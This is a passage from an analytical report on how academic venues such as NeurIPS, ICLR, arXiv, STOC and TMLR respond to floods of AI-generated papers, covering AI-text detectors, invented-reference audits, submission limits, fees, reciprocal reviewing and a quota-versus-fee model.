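Several of the model's assumptions need scrutiny. Achim treats reviewers and researchers as separate groups, and notes that merging them would make the problem worse because a rush to write papers would draw people away from reviewing. The model holds the cost of a reviewer's hour fixed as papers become cheaper to produce. Achim also assumes that reviewers volunteer for the sake of science, which fits a cited survey where respondents gave a paper's likely contribution as one of their main reasons for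 agreeing to review. Employers' expectations and tiredness matter too, and the model includes them in the cost of an hour.

The theorem shows that a threshold exists but not where it is, so an editor cannot use it to judge whether peer review has already passed that point. The decline can also stop if the editor ends up treating all papers alike. The ScholarOne figures show about a third fewer reviews per person, which looks like reviewers withdrawing, but the ecology journals showed the same trend long before AI made text easy to produce. The evidence is better for the first half of the argument. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among manuscripts written with a language model, more sophisticated prose went with a lower chance of publication, the opposite of the pattern among human-written ones. This is evidence about prose style rather than scope, though both used to take effort.

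### Early signs of overload

A venue exceeds its reviewing capacity some weeks before it misses a decision date. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, describes problems that are easy to overlook as they emerge: reviewer fatigue, triage by editors, slower decisions and shifting thresholds for acceptance.

Chairs can detect poor matching between reviewers and papers before reviewing begins. AAAI-26 scored how well each reviewer suited each paper by comparing the paper's text with the reviewer's past work and adjusting for the reviewer's bids. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference's software kept 97.2% of the highest achievable total score while blocking suspicious pairings, such as two people who had bid on each other's papers. More than half of the reviewers who had placed a positive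 bid received only papers they had bid on. This is good evidence that software can match reviewers at that scale in under half an hour. But the 97.2% figure compares two ways of assigning the same pool of reviewers, so it would be just as high if the pool had become less expert since the year before. To detect such a decline, a chair has to compare the average match score with the previous year's, using the same scoring method, and count the papers for which no reviewer scores well.

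NeurIPS had more trouble. In 2025 its chairs relied less on reviewers' bids for papers and more on automatic matching. They could not assume that everyone was bidding honestly, but they think the automatic matching added noise of its own.

Delays are hard to interpret as a sign of reviewer shortage. In 2024, during the recruitment crisis, ScholarOne recorded the largest one-year fall since 2018 in the average time from submission to acceptance. That average covers only accepted papers, so it leaves out those that waited for months and were not accepted. The number of papers still missing a review on the due date is more informative. AAAI-26 assigned three ordinary reviewers to every paper in the first phase, but Jenkins and Taylor report only that every paper received at least two human reviews, so some of the assigned reviews probably never arrived.

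Shallow reviews are difficult to count. Reviews at ICLR have been getting shorter, but a clearer sign is that the NeurIPS chairs noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised their scores simply to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in the private discussion with the area chair. Such a score is worse than a missing one because it looks like support. Chairs can check for this by comparing score increases with what the same reviewers write in private.

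Senior people can run out before reviewers do. NeurIPS 2025 had 20,518 reviewers, nearly one for every paper, and 1,663 area chairs with about 13 papers each, a normal load. But it had only 199 senior area chairs, or 108 papers each, more than twice the usual maximum of 50. Program chairs turn to senior area chairs when reviewers and area chairs disagree, which happens more often when the reviewers are inexperienced.

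A rise in desk rejections is often the clearest sign that submissions are outgrowing the supply of reviewers. Dahl reports that editors using ScholarOne desk-rejected 1.69 papers for every one they accepted in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Desk rejections grew by 72% over those years and all decisions by 43%, which implies that acceptances grew by only about 17%. Worse submissions would produce this pattern, but so would editors who have quietly raised their standards because they can no longer find reviewers for borderline papers. An editor can tell the two apart by checking whether a sample of this year's desk rejections would have gone out for review three years ago.

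## Rules on AI-written text, disclosure and detection

A desk rejection saves time only if the editor can justify it without doing the reviewers' work. This is difficult with an AI-generated paper because the most serious faults are usually in the proofs or experiments. Many venues therefore make rules about things that are quicker to check, such as who wrote the prose and whether the cited works exist.

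### The choices open to a venue

Most venues bar AI systems from being authors, though a few trials have required AI authors. Springer Nature and Elsevier adopted the bar in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and told authors to disclose their use of such tools. An author has to answer questions about a paper, correct it if necessary and take the blame if it is fraudulent, and a program can't do any of that. ICLR's 2026 policy requires a human author even if a language model produced all of the research. The rule takes almost no effort to enforce, but it doesn't reduce the number of submissions, because the person who runs a research agent can put their own name on its papers.

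Disclosure rules give reviewers some idea of where to look harder. For 2027, ICLR requires every paper to include a section on AI use, which doesn't count toward the page limit, and asks for some of the same information on the submission form. In its sample text, authors list the tasks they gave to AI and explain how they checked the results, for instance by having two authors test the generated code. ICLR requires disclosure of some uses and only recommends it for others, with odd results. Read literally, the policy requires disclosure from an author who writes a paper in Korean and has a model translate it, but not from one who has a model draft it in English.

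Disclosure also depends on authors being honest and on editors acting when they aren't. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes being asked three times in two months to review papers that looked largely machine-written. All three journals required disclosure, but the authors' statements were missing or incomplete. The editors said they would do nothing, in some cases because the publisher had ruled out formal enforcement. This is one reviewer's experience, and Munger identified the AI text by eye.

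Another option is to judge the text on its quality, however it was produced. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) comes close to this. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, lists "low-quality AI-generated content" among the abuses of peer review, which makes poor quality the offence. The chairs may reject every submission by anyone who co-wrote the offending paper, even if they knew nothing about the abuse, so a professor with 15 submissions could lose all of them over one student's paper.

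Munger wants journal editors to reject bad AI-written papers for being bad, without having to mention AI. He guesses that taking a paper through review to a first decision takes 20 times as long as a desk rejection. Editors would not need a detector or have to accuse anyone of using AI. But the approach relies on the editor's taste in prose, so editors may reject careful science written in clumsy English and accept fluent papers with no substance.

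### The NeurIPS 2026 position-paper case

The position-paper track of NeurIPS 2026 went furthest in banning AI-written prose, allowing AI to do little more than copy-edit the text. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The track's chairs object that a reader can't tell an AI-written paper that its author checked carefully from one that nobody checked, which leaves the checking to reviewers. They grant that an author could let a model do the writing, check every line and make sure that all the ideas were human.

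The chairs ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. Pangram flagged every window in 273 papers (28.2%), giving them a score of 100%, although a paper can score 100% without being entirely AI-written.

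The chairs found this surprisingly high. In the same track a year earlier, 8.2% of papers had scored 100%. They also tested 159 papers from the 2022 edition of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. These papers all predate ChatGPT, so they were a useful check for false alarms, and none reached 50%.

A 300-word window can exaggerate AI use, because a small machine-written portion may be enough to flag the whole window. The chairs repeated the test with windows of about 100 words. Only 2.2% of papers then scored 100%, and the share that scored at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Shorter windows also miss more AI-written text. Ten ChatGPT-written papers all scored 100% with the long windows, but none did with the 100-word windows, and three fell below 90%.

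The chairs then tested whether permitted editing could trigger the detector. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, rework it in ways ranging from proofreading to writing a new passage from a one-sentence plan. They report that Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits and flagged the clearly forbidden ones. When the model finished a passage a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less. The chairs classed heavy line editing, reorganised paragraphs and translation as "borderline permissible".

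The final decisions combined the score with other evidence.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | none | rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | an author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper desk-rejected | rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | the authors denied using AI or declared nothing | rejected | 22 |
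| 80% to 90% | none | asked for evidence | 123 |

The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%), normally without appeal, and asked authors for evidence about another 123 (12.7%). About 123 papers had scored at least 90% with the shorter windows, so the 79 presumably include some of those. A paper that scored 60% could stay in if its authors admitted to using AI but not if they denied it.

Authors had until June 15 to provide an online copy of each of the 123 papers with its version history. They had to mark one version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the text afterwards. The June newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) repeats the counts but gives no outcome, and the conference does not appear to have published how many of the 123 papers passed.

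### What the false-positive rate leaves out

The chairs cite internal and external audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If people had written all 969 papers without AI, the expected number of wrongly flagged papers would be less than

969 × 0.001 = 0.97

or under one paper. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested the same version of Pangram on 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. It flagged one. At that rate, 969 human-written papers would produce about 0.2 false flags. The chairs took action on 301 papers, so mistakes about purely human prose can explain almost none of them, at least if the authors write like those in PNAS.

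The same false-positive rate leads to more false accusations at a larger venue, and to a larger share of false accusations at one where few authors use AI. At 0.1%, about 40 of ICLR's 40,458 submissions for 2027 could be wrongly flagged. If only 10 papers in 1,000 are AI-written and the detector catches all of them, it will also flag about one of the other 990, so about one accusation in eleven will be false.

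These audits count a flag as false only if the text contains no AI writing. The NeurIPS rule allowed some, so the chairs also needed to know how often Pangram flags permitted editing. Their evidence on this is ten short passages for each kind of edit. If the true rate were 26%, a test of ten passages would still produce no flags about one time in twenty. A paper was rejected outright only if most of its windows scored high, which protects authors who used AI on a few paragraphs but gives less protection to someone who put the whole paper through the same heavy edit. If 300 of the 969 papers had only permitted editing and Pangram gave 2% of them a high score, six would be wrongly flagged, many times more than the published rate implies.

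Error rates also depend on which detector verdicts a venue counts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay as AI. Pangram's false positives rose sharply when a "mixed" label also counted as AI use, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a proposal to set a maximum false positive rate, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that rate. A 0.5% rate would allow about five false flags among 969 human-written papers.

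A paper correctly flagged as AI-written doesn't necessarily contain bad research. The NeurIPS rule allowed AI in the research, so a person could write up an argument that an agent had devised without breaking the rule. ICLR was more cautious with detectors in 2026, using them only to pick out papers for a closer look. It promised to act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

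Detectors also miss a lot of AI text, and the share they miss depends on the model that wrote it. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite PNAS abstracts from their key points. The detector Pangram classified 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, a recent Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Authors who break the same rule in the same way can therefore have very different chances of being caught.

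Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, each of which flagged about 1% of human abstracts. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly everything, but falsely flagged one human abstract in eight. A venue therefore has to retest its detector whenever a major model comes out. Munger, who thinks Pangram is good enough to run on every paper, reports a colleague's worry that bureaucracies will keep using a detector long after it has stopped being useful.

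### Invented references

An invented reference is easier to prove than AI-written prose, because anyone can search for the cited work and fail to find it. The invented reference also shows that no author checked that citation.

In the ICLR 2026 check described earlier, at least three people looked at each paper the software flagged. ICLR desk-rejected every paper confirmed to contain invented material and let its authors appeal. These cases were among that year's 779 desk rejections, a high rate for ICLR.

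Software can't yet identify bad references alone. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references, of which 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had serious errors. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. The tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 bad ones. At these rates, the tools would raise between 11 and 30 false alarms on a paper with 40 genuine references. Checking these would take someone 22 to 60 minutes, at two minutes each. The test used only three documents, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

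The best-known count of invented references comes from an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, published in The Lancet in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team's software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the citation. If they didn't match, it searched four databases for the title. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The share grew to one in 458 for 2025, and papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 reached one in 277. The system's precision was 91%, so some of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the affected papers remain uncorrected.

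The Lancet audit's figure of one in 277 is probably an underestimate, because the audit could check only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers. That left out about 28 million references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for titles instead. Some real references also fail to match, so the researchers used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the rise since then to language models. They estimate that papers in PubMed Central contained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice what the Lancet audit found in more than three years. Their estimate for the whole of 2025, across PubMed Central and three preprint servers, is 146,932. The method can't identify which references are invented, and it assumes that the rate of ordinary citation errors has stayed constant.

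Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. In the Lancet audit, 91% had one or two. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with no match for at least half their references had risen by only 0.1 percentage points. A rule against invented references therefore mostly catches researchers who accepted a model's suggestions without checking them. It may miss an AI-generated paper, since a research agent can look up each citation before using it. A title search also doesn't catch real papers cited for claims they don't contain, which Zhao and colleagues think is the more common problem.

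Penalties for citing non-existent works vary by conference. ACL, a conference on language technology, found such citations in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, according to Badalova and Mayr. ACL required these papers to go through the normal resubmission process. Its sister conference EMNLP checks every reference with software from the detection company GPTZero, and its senior committee members verify the flagged ones. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and exclude all the paper's authors from EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

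### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv announced a ban of its own in May 2026, although it does not peer-review papers. Authors lose the right to post for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave invented references as an example, according to 404 Media. Another was a leftover note from a chatbot telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Authors may still use AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that a section chair must confirm the evidence and that authors can appeal.

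Dietterich said that authors who return after a ban must first get each new paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. This shifts some of the checking to those venues' reviewers. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which arXiv will require prior acceptance in some cases and will typically drop the requirement after three papers. Co-authors share responsibility if they consented to the submission. For collaborations of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper.

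Under the ban, arXiv does not have to judge prose style, but someone still has to decide each case. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can do this at scale. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references match no known work has risen by 3.6 percentage points, which is about 10,000 papers a year at the 2025 submission rate. If moderators and section chairs together spent half an hour on each, they would need 5,000 hours a year, before any appeals. Richardson points out that careless authors have little to fear if arXiv pursues only a few cases. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators before the ban.

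In the same article, Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes the ban because she expects it to hit mainly paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers. Zhao and colleagues' data suggest it would affect a broader group. ArXiv papers with invented references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those in a matched comparison group, and invented references were most common in papers by one author or a small team.

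### Savings, costs and wrongly accused authors

At 16 hours of reviewing per paper, as in the earlier example, the 178 rejections at NeurIPS saved about 2,850 hours, or 1.6 years of full-time work. The saving is smaller if the authors submit the same papers elsewhere. Five chairs also had to design the tests, set the thresholds and read the evidence that authors sent in. If they spent an hour on each of the 123 disputed papers, the total would be far less than the 1,968 hours needed to review them. But that hour is wasted whenever an appeal succeeds, because the paper then goes to reviewers anyway.

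The chairs limited their own workload by putting the burden of proof on authors. They consider it wrong to make the research community do the work of drawing finer distinctions between responsible and irresponsible use. An author who kept drafts in a plain file and overwrote them each day has no version history to show, even if the work was honest. The chairs said they might accept other evidence if an author could justify it.

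Authors writing in a second language face several of these risks. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research in which detectors flagged non-native English writers more often and professional editing changed the error rate. Their low figure for Pangram comes from abstracts that a leading journal had already edited, so it is weak evidence about a second-language author's rough draft. These authors also have the most reason to use a model for translation or heavy line editing, the uses NeurIPS called borderline. A chair can measure the risk by running the detector on papers that second-language authors wrote before 2022, and on the same papers after a model has polished them.

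Some reviewers are no longer waiting for venues to address AI-written papers. In *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, Hullman and Siddiq (2026) invite colleagues to decline to review any paper whose prose seems mostly AI-generated. They acknowledge that prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and they don't want it to decide acceptance on its own. They want to make venues find better evidence of that involvement before sending a paper out for review. In the meantime, editors have to find another reviewer each time someone declines.

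In August 2026, Nihar Shah, a co-editor-in-chief of TMLR, picked ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected and invited their authors to a call to answer questions about them, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. One paper was withdrawn, one author was too busy and another didn't turn up. Authors came to discuss the other seven papers, and for three of these they couldn't answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant. TMLR rejected all ten. The test works whatever language model the authors used, and it allows for imperfect English better than judging the prose does. Since Shah chose papers that were already heading for rejection, the result doesn't show how common such authors are. The test also required a chief editor to hold seven meetings about papers that the journal already planned to reject.

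## Limits, fees and reviewing duties for authors

Detectors, reference checks and interviews with authors all take someone's time for each suspicious paper. A limit on submissions takes much less time, because software can count how often a name appears. Venues have other options that, like a limit, don't require anyone to decide whether a paper is AI-generated. They can charge authors for each paper, make them review in return, reward reviewers with credits, or publish the names of everyone who submits.

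### The limits at ICLR 2027

For its 2027 edition, ICLR limits each person to 20 papers as an author, and to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a person needs at least one accepted paper at a venue on ICLR's list, which covers machine learning, language technology, computer vision and robotics. ICLR flags excess papers when authors submit their abstracts. If anyone is still over a limit at the paper deadline, ICLR desk-rejects papers at random until everyone is within the limits. This gives authors who are over a limit a reason to withdraw their weakest papers before the deadline.

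The evidence for the one-paper limit comes from the previous year. The ICLR chairs report that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author who served as a reviewer. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of other papers. That suggests an acceptance rate of roughly one in five, since the conference accepted 39% of all papers that reached a decision. These papers were weaker on average, but the chairs say that many were excellent. The chairs' figures don't quite fit the conference's retrospective. A quarter of 20% of 19,525 submissions is 976 papers, but ICLR counted only 779 desk rejections in total, so the chairs may have started from a larger set of submissions.

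The one-paper limit would have made a modest difference in 2026. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer, or 8% of all submissions, came from authors who had submitted more than one such paper. If each of those authors had submitted two, the limit would have removed half of these papers, or 4% of all submissions. The chairs expected many more papers without a reviewer in 2027.

Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the 20-paper limit in 2026, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs say they could have defended a much lower limit, but they decided against one because junior researchers in large groups can't always control which papers their supervisor joins. A supervisor who exceeded a tight limit could cause a student's only paper to be rejected.

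A team without a qualified reviewer can get around the one-paper limit by adding one as an author. The chairs admit that the rule gives established researchers an incentive to offer "gift authorships", in which they join the author list of a paper they did no work on, and ask people to report such deals. The 20-paper limit is partly meant to contain this, but one willing researcher can still do it for up to 20 papers.

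Zhong (2026), in the ICML paper *Position*, suspects that teams over a limit drop a name and submit the paper anyway, but has no direct evidence of this. At ICLR 2025, the busiest author was on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author of more than seven. Most of a very prolific researcher's papers therefore have other first authors, who can submit without them.

Despite the limits, the number of papers to review about doubled, to 40,458. Hiemstra (2026) put the number at 60,000 in a social media post in October, but that unofficial count may include withdrawals, desk rejections and abstracts that never became papers. The total might have been higher without the limits, but neither count is evidence of that. A limit per person also doesn't stop the total from growing as more people submit.

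### Limits at arXiv and elsewhere

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. It already limited each submitter to three active submissions at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 submissions that September, twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators.

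Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, the first month under the new limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. Growth showed no sign of slowing, though one month is limited evidence.

A limit of two papers a month allows 24 a year, more than most people write. It also applies only to the person who submits the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. A few people who share a research agent could do the same. Avasthi (2026) objects that the supply of moderators now determines how much science people can post. Avasthi also objects that rejected submissions count toward the limit, but moderators have to read those too.

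*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) lists several journals with their own submission limits. TMLR introduced annual quotas in the summer of 2026. According to Lawford, its submissions had tripled in a year, and many people had sent four to six papers within a week or two. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, also adopted a limit for 2027, which its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026).

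| Venue | Limit per person | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers, at most one of them without a qualified reviewer | one edition |
| STOC 2027 | 5 papers | one edition |
| arXiv | 2 new papers, counted against the submitter | calendar month |
| The Accounting Review | 8 first-round submissions | any 24 months |
| Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory | 3 submissions, with at most 2 desk rejections | calendar year, from 2027 |

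Authors can stay under a generous submission limit and still split one result into several papers. ICML 2026 has a rule against these "thinly sliced contributions". Agarwal and colleagues explain that the conference treats all of an author's submissions as prior work to each other. If two are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other, and the authors must attach anonymous copies so that reviewers can see how much the papers overlap. The chairs may desk-reject all submissions by authors who break the rule. Honest authors can comply with little effort, but a reviewer who wants to check for overlap must read a second paper. Teams can avoid the rule by listing different authors on each paper.

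### Submission fees

Submission fees make authors pay for each extra paper. Fourie found that, as of July 2026, 113 of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers charge for submission, including 34 of the top 50 but only one of the bottom 50. The median fee is $143. The data come from an automated search, which recorded 337 journals as having no fee only because it didn't find one, so a few more may charge.

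A $143 fee is about what it cost to produce The AI Scientist's paper, and about 60 times the $2.33 estimate for a merely plausible one. It would make flooding a journal with junk expensive. It would cover less than a tenth of a $1,600 review, but journals could still use it to pay referees. A journal that sends half its submissions to two referees each receives an average of one report per submission, so the fee would fund $143 per report.

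The main weakness of a fee at one journal is that authors can go to another. Fourie illustrates this with a simple chain of five journals. If half of all papers move on after each failed attempt, the expected number of attempts per paper is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 1.94

If every rejected paper is sent to another journal, the number of attempts is five. A fee therefore saves referees work only if it reduces the number of attempts or sends authors to journals that use fewer reports. Otherwise it moves the work from one journal to another. Someone who lets an agent resubmit automatically would make close to five attempts, and would face fewer fees as the paper moved to lower-ranked journals, which rarely charge them.

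How well a fee deters weak submissions also depends on when it is due. A fee due only on acceptance does little to deter someone who submits a hundred weak papers, because they pay nothing for the ones that are rejected. Refunding a fee after desk rejection has a similar flaw, because the weakest papers are the most likely to be desk rejected.

Long waits also discourage submissions. Economics journals require authors to submit each paper to one journal at a time, so a slow decision delays it by months, and Fourie shows that a slow journal can keep its queue down with a smaller fee. Waiting probably deters a young researcher with one paper much more than someone with fifty machine-made papers, who can have all fifty under review at once.

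Fees are hardest on authors without a grant or employer to pay them. Fourie found waivers for authors in low-income countries at 88 journals, but these don't help poorly funded researchers in rich countries. According to Zhong, IJCAI-ECAI 2026, an AI conference, charged $100 per paper from the second submission onward, so authors with a single paper paid nothing. Some venues use both fees and limits. California Management Review introduced a fee in September 2026 after finding that its submission limits were not enough.

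### When a quota selects better papers than a fee

Lawford compares a quota with a fee that produces the same expected number of papers to review. In the model, each author has M finished manuscripts and knows which ones are better. A manuscript's value is a random number between 0 and 1, plus an amount θ that is higher for authors whose work is generally better. Under a quota, all authors submit their best K manuscripts. Under a fee, each author submits every manuscript whose random part is above a personal cut-off d, which depends on how much the fee burdens the author and how highly the author rates the work. The expected reviewing loads are equal when the average cut-off is 1 − K/M.

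The average value of the papers that reach reviewers is then

quota: θ̄ + 1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))

fee: θ̄ + 1 − K/(2M) − (M/(2K)) × (σ² + 2γ)

where θ̄ is the average of θ, σ² is the variance of the cut-offs across authors, and γ is the covariance between an author's cut-off and θ. The quota does at least as well as the fee when

σ² + 2γ ≥ K(M − K) / (M²(M + 1))

If all authors have the same cut-off, the left side is zero and a fee works better than a quota. With the fee, an author with four excellent manuscripts can submit all four and an author with none submits nothing, whereas under a quota of two both submit two. The fee loses this advantage when authors respond to it very differently.

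If two equally good authors have ten manuscripts each and the quota is two, the papers they submit under the quota have an average value of 0.864. Under the fee, the first author pays from a grant and has a cut-off of 0.7, while the second pays out of pocket and has a cut-off of 0.9. On average, the first submits three papers with an average value of 0.85, and the second submits one with an average value of 0.95. The overall average is 0.875, which is higher than under the quota. The variance of the cut-offs is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.0145 given by the right side of the condition.

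If the cut-offs are 0.65 and 0.95 instead, the variance is 0.0225 and the quota does better. The first author submits 3.5 papers on average, worth 0.825 each, and the second submits one only half the time. The average value of the submitted papers drops to 0.844, because reviewers are reading the first author's mediocre papers while the second author holds back better ones.

A small difference in quality between the authors can also reverse the result. Suppose the cut-offs are still the original 0.7 and 0.9, but every manuscript by the second author is worth 0.1 more. The fee now holds back the stronger author, and the quota does better, by 0.914 to 0.900. If the stronger author has the grant instead, the fee does better than before.

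The comparison changes as manuscripts become easier to produce, because the fee has to rise to keep the reviewing load constant. In one of Lawford's examples, half the authors are 1.5 times as sensitive to the fee as the others, and the quota is again two. Once everyone has 12 manuscripts, the more sensitive half submit nothing under the fee. The average value is 0.833 under the fee and 0.885 under the quota. This complete exclusion depends on assuming that a manuscript's value has a ceiling. Without a ceiling, even the most sensitive authors would occasionally have a paper worth the fee.

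The case for the quota depends on authors being able to rank their own work. Lawford cites evidence that they are better at ranking than at predicting success. In one conference survey, the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, when about 25% of papers were accepted. At ICML, though, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. People who haven't read the papers their agent wrote can't rank them. If they pick two of ten at random, the average value of the chosen papers is 0.5 instead of 0.864, and the quota reduces the number of papers without improving the selection.

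### Reviewing in return

Reciprocal reviewing requires authors to do some of the reviewing that their submissions create. At ICLR 2027, anyone on three or more papers must review at least six, and each submission needs an author registered to review at least three. Papers by teams with no qualified reviewer are exempt. If someone on three or more papers doesn't finish their reviews on time, the chairs may desk-reject their submissions. ICLR also had these duties in 2026, so they were already in force when submissions doubled.

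An author's reviewing duties don't grow with the number of papers. Someone on 20 papers owes only six reviews, while those papers need 62 at the early-November average of 3.1 reviews each. If that person is the registered reviewer for all 20 and no co-author has to review, other people have to write the remaining 56. This could happen when a gift author is listed on papers by 20 teams of newcomers.

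Zhong objects mainly on grounds of quality, because many authors contributed one specialised piece to a paper and can't judge general submissions. A person who reviews only to protect a submission will probably do the minimum. In 2026, AAAI told reviewers to "do your best" on papers outside their expertise. Some reviewers hand the work to a language model. At ICML 2026, a hidden watermark exposed about 1% of reviews as machine-written under a policy that forbade it.

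Venues can punish reviewers who neglect the job. In 2025, CVPR, a computer vision conference, desk-rejected 19 papers because their authors included highly irresponsible reviewers. It would otherwise have accepted those papers. Zhong thinks such a harsh penalty works only in blatant cases, such as when a reviewer disappears, and can't deal with someone who writes "needs more experiments" on every paper.

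### Credits earned by reviewing

Zhong proposes a milder system in which researchers earn and spend "OpenReview Points". As an illustration, an ordinary review would earn one point, an emergency review two, and an award for outstanding reviewing three more. Reviewers could use five points to skip an assignment, 50 to get an additional expert on a disputed paper, and 100 to get free conference registration. Authors would also put down a deposit of perhaps ten points per paper and lose it if the paper failed to meet a basic standard. Low scores from all the reviewers could identify such papers. Experiments at NeurIPS found that independent groups of reviewers agree most about clear rejections.

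At those rates, an author would lose the equivalent of ten reviews for a bad paper, about three times as many as an ICLR paper uses. Unlike a fee, the deposit doesn't depend on how much money the author has. It favours people with time to spare, and newcomers would need some free points. Using those free points would also be the easiest way around the deposit, if a team could keep finding new people and submitting under their names.

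People could also collect points with quick or machine-written reviews, or add a co-author who has many points. Zhong would limit how many points a person can earn per round, require more points for repeated use of a privilege, reserve some privileges for lead authors and ban transfers of points. Other reviewers and the area chair could vote to deduct points for a bad review. Someone would have to run the system and hear appeals, and the points would be much more useful if several conferences accepted them. Zhong reports no experiment showing that the system would work. Conferences already use a simpler reward. In 2026, ICML gave free registration to the top 25% of its reviewers.

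### Public names and author videos

ICLR also names every author after its decisions, which gives people a reason not to submit weak papers. Authors can't avoid this by withdrawing a paper, because ICLR then names them immediately. The chairs argue that people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to put their names to the paper whatever the outcome. Public naming requires almost nothing of the organisers. It should deter established researchers most, since they have a reputation to protect. It may also discourage careful beginners who fear a permanent record of an early rejection.

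Publishing authors' names can only deter those who know what is in their papers. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR 2027 submissions with signs of unfinished work, such as blank placeholders or notes that the reported results are hypothetical and should be replaced with real measurements. Shah cautions that such notes don't establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to deceive. But the authors submitted these papers even though the conference would publish their names.

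STOC 2027 goes further by making submissions public under their authors' names from the start and requiring a video for each in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but the program committee is concerned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The drawback of naming authors this early is that reviewers can no longer judge a paper without knowing who wrote it.

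The two previous editions of STOC drew about 800 submissions each, and the conference's public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. Submissions more than doubled despite the limit of five papers, the public names and the videos, although they might have grown even more without these measures. A video takes an author some time to make and gives reviewers a quick impression of whether the author understands the paper. It is easier to fake than the live interviews at TMLR because the author can read a script written by a language model and does not have to answer questions.

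## Trials that sent AI-generated papers to human reviewers

Several teams have tested the quality of AI-generated papers by giving them to expert reviewers. The results range from an acceptance at a leading conference to a "strong reject", and much of the variation comes from how each team set up its trial.

### Choices in designing a trial

A team can submit an AI-generated paper as if it were any other, or it can ask the venue first, which lets the organisers limit the number of AI-generated papers. The reviewers are taking part in an experiment, and universities usually require an ethics board to approve experiments on people.

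Deciding what to tell the reviewers is harder. Reviewers who know that a program wrote the paper may judge it more harshly or look harder for invented references. Those who don't know give a fairer comparison with human papers, but they haven't agreed to spend time on a machine's work. One compromise is to tell all the reviewers that a few submissions are AI-generated without saying which.

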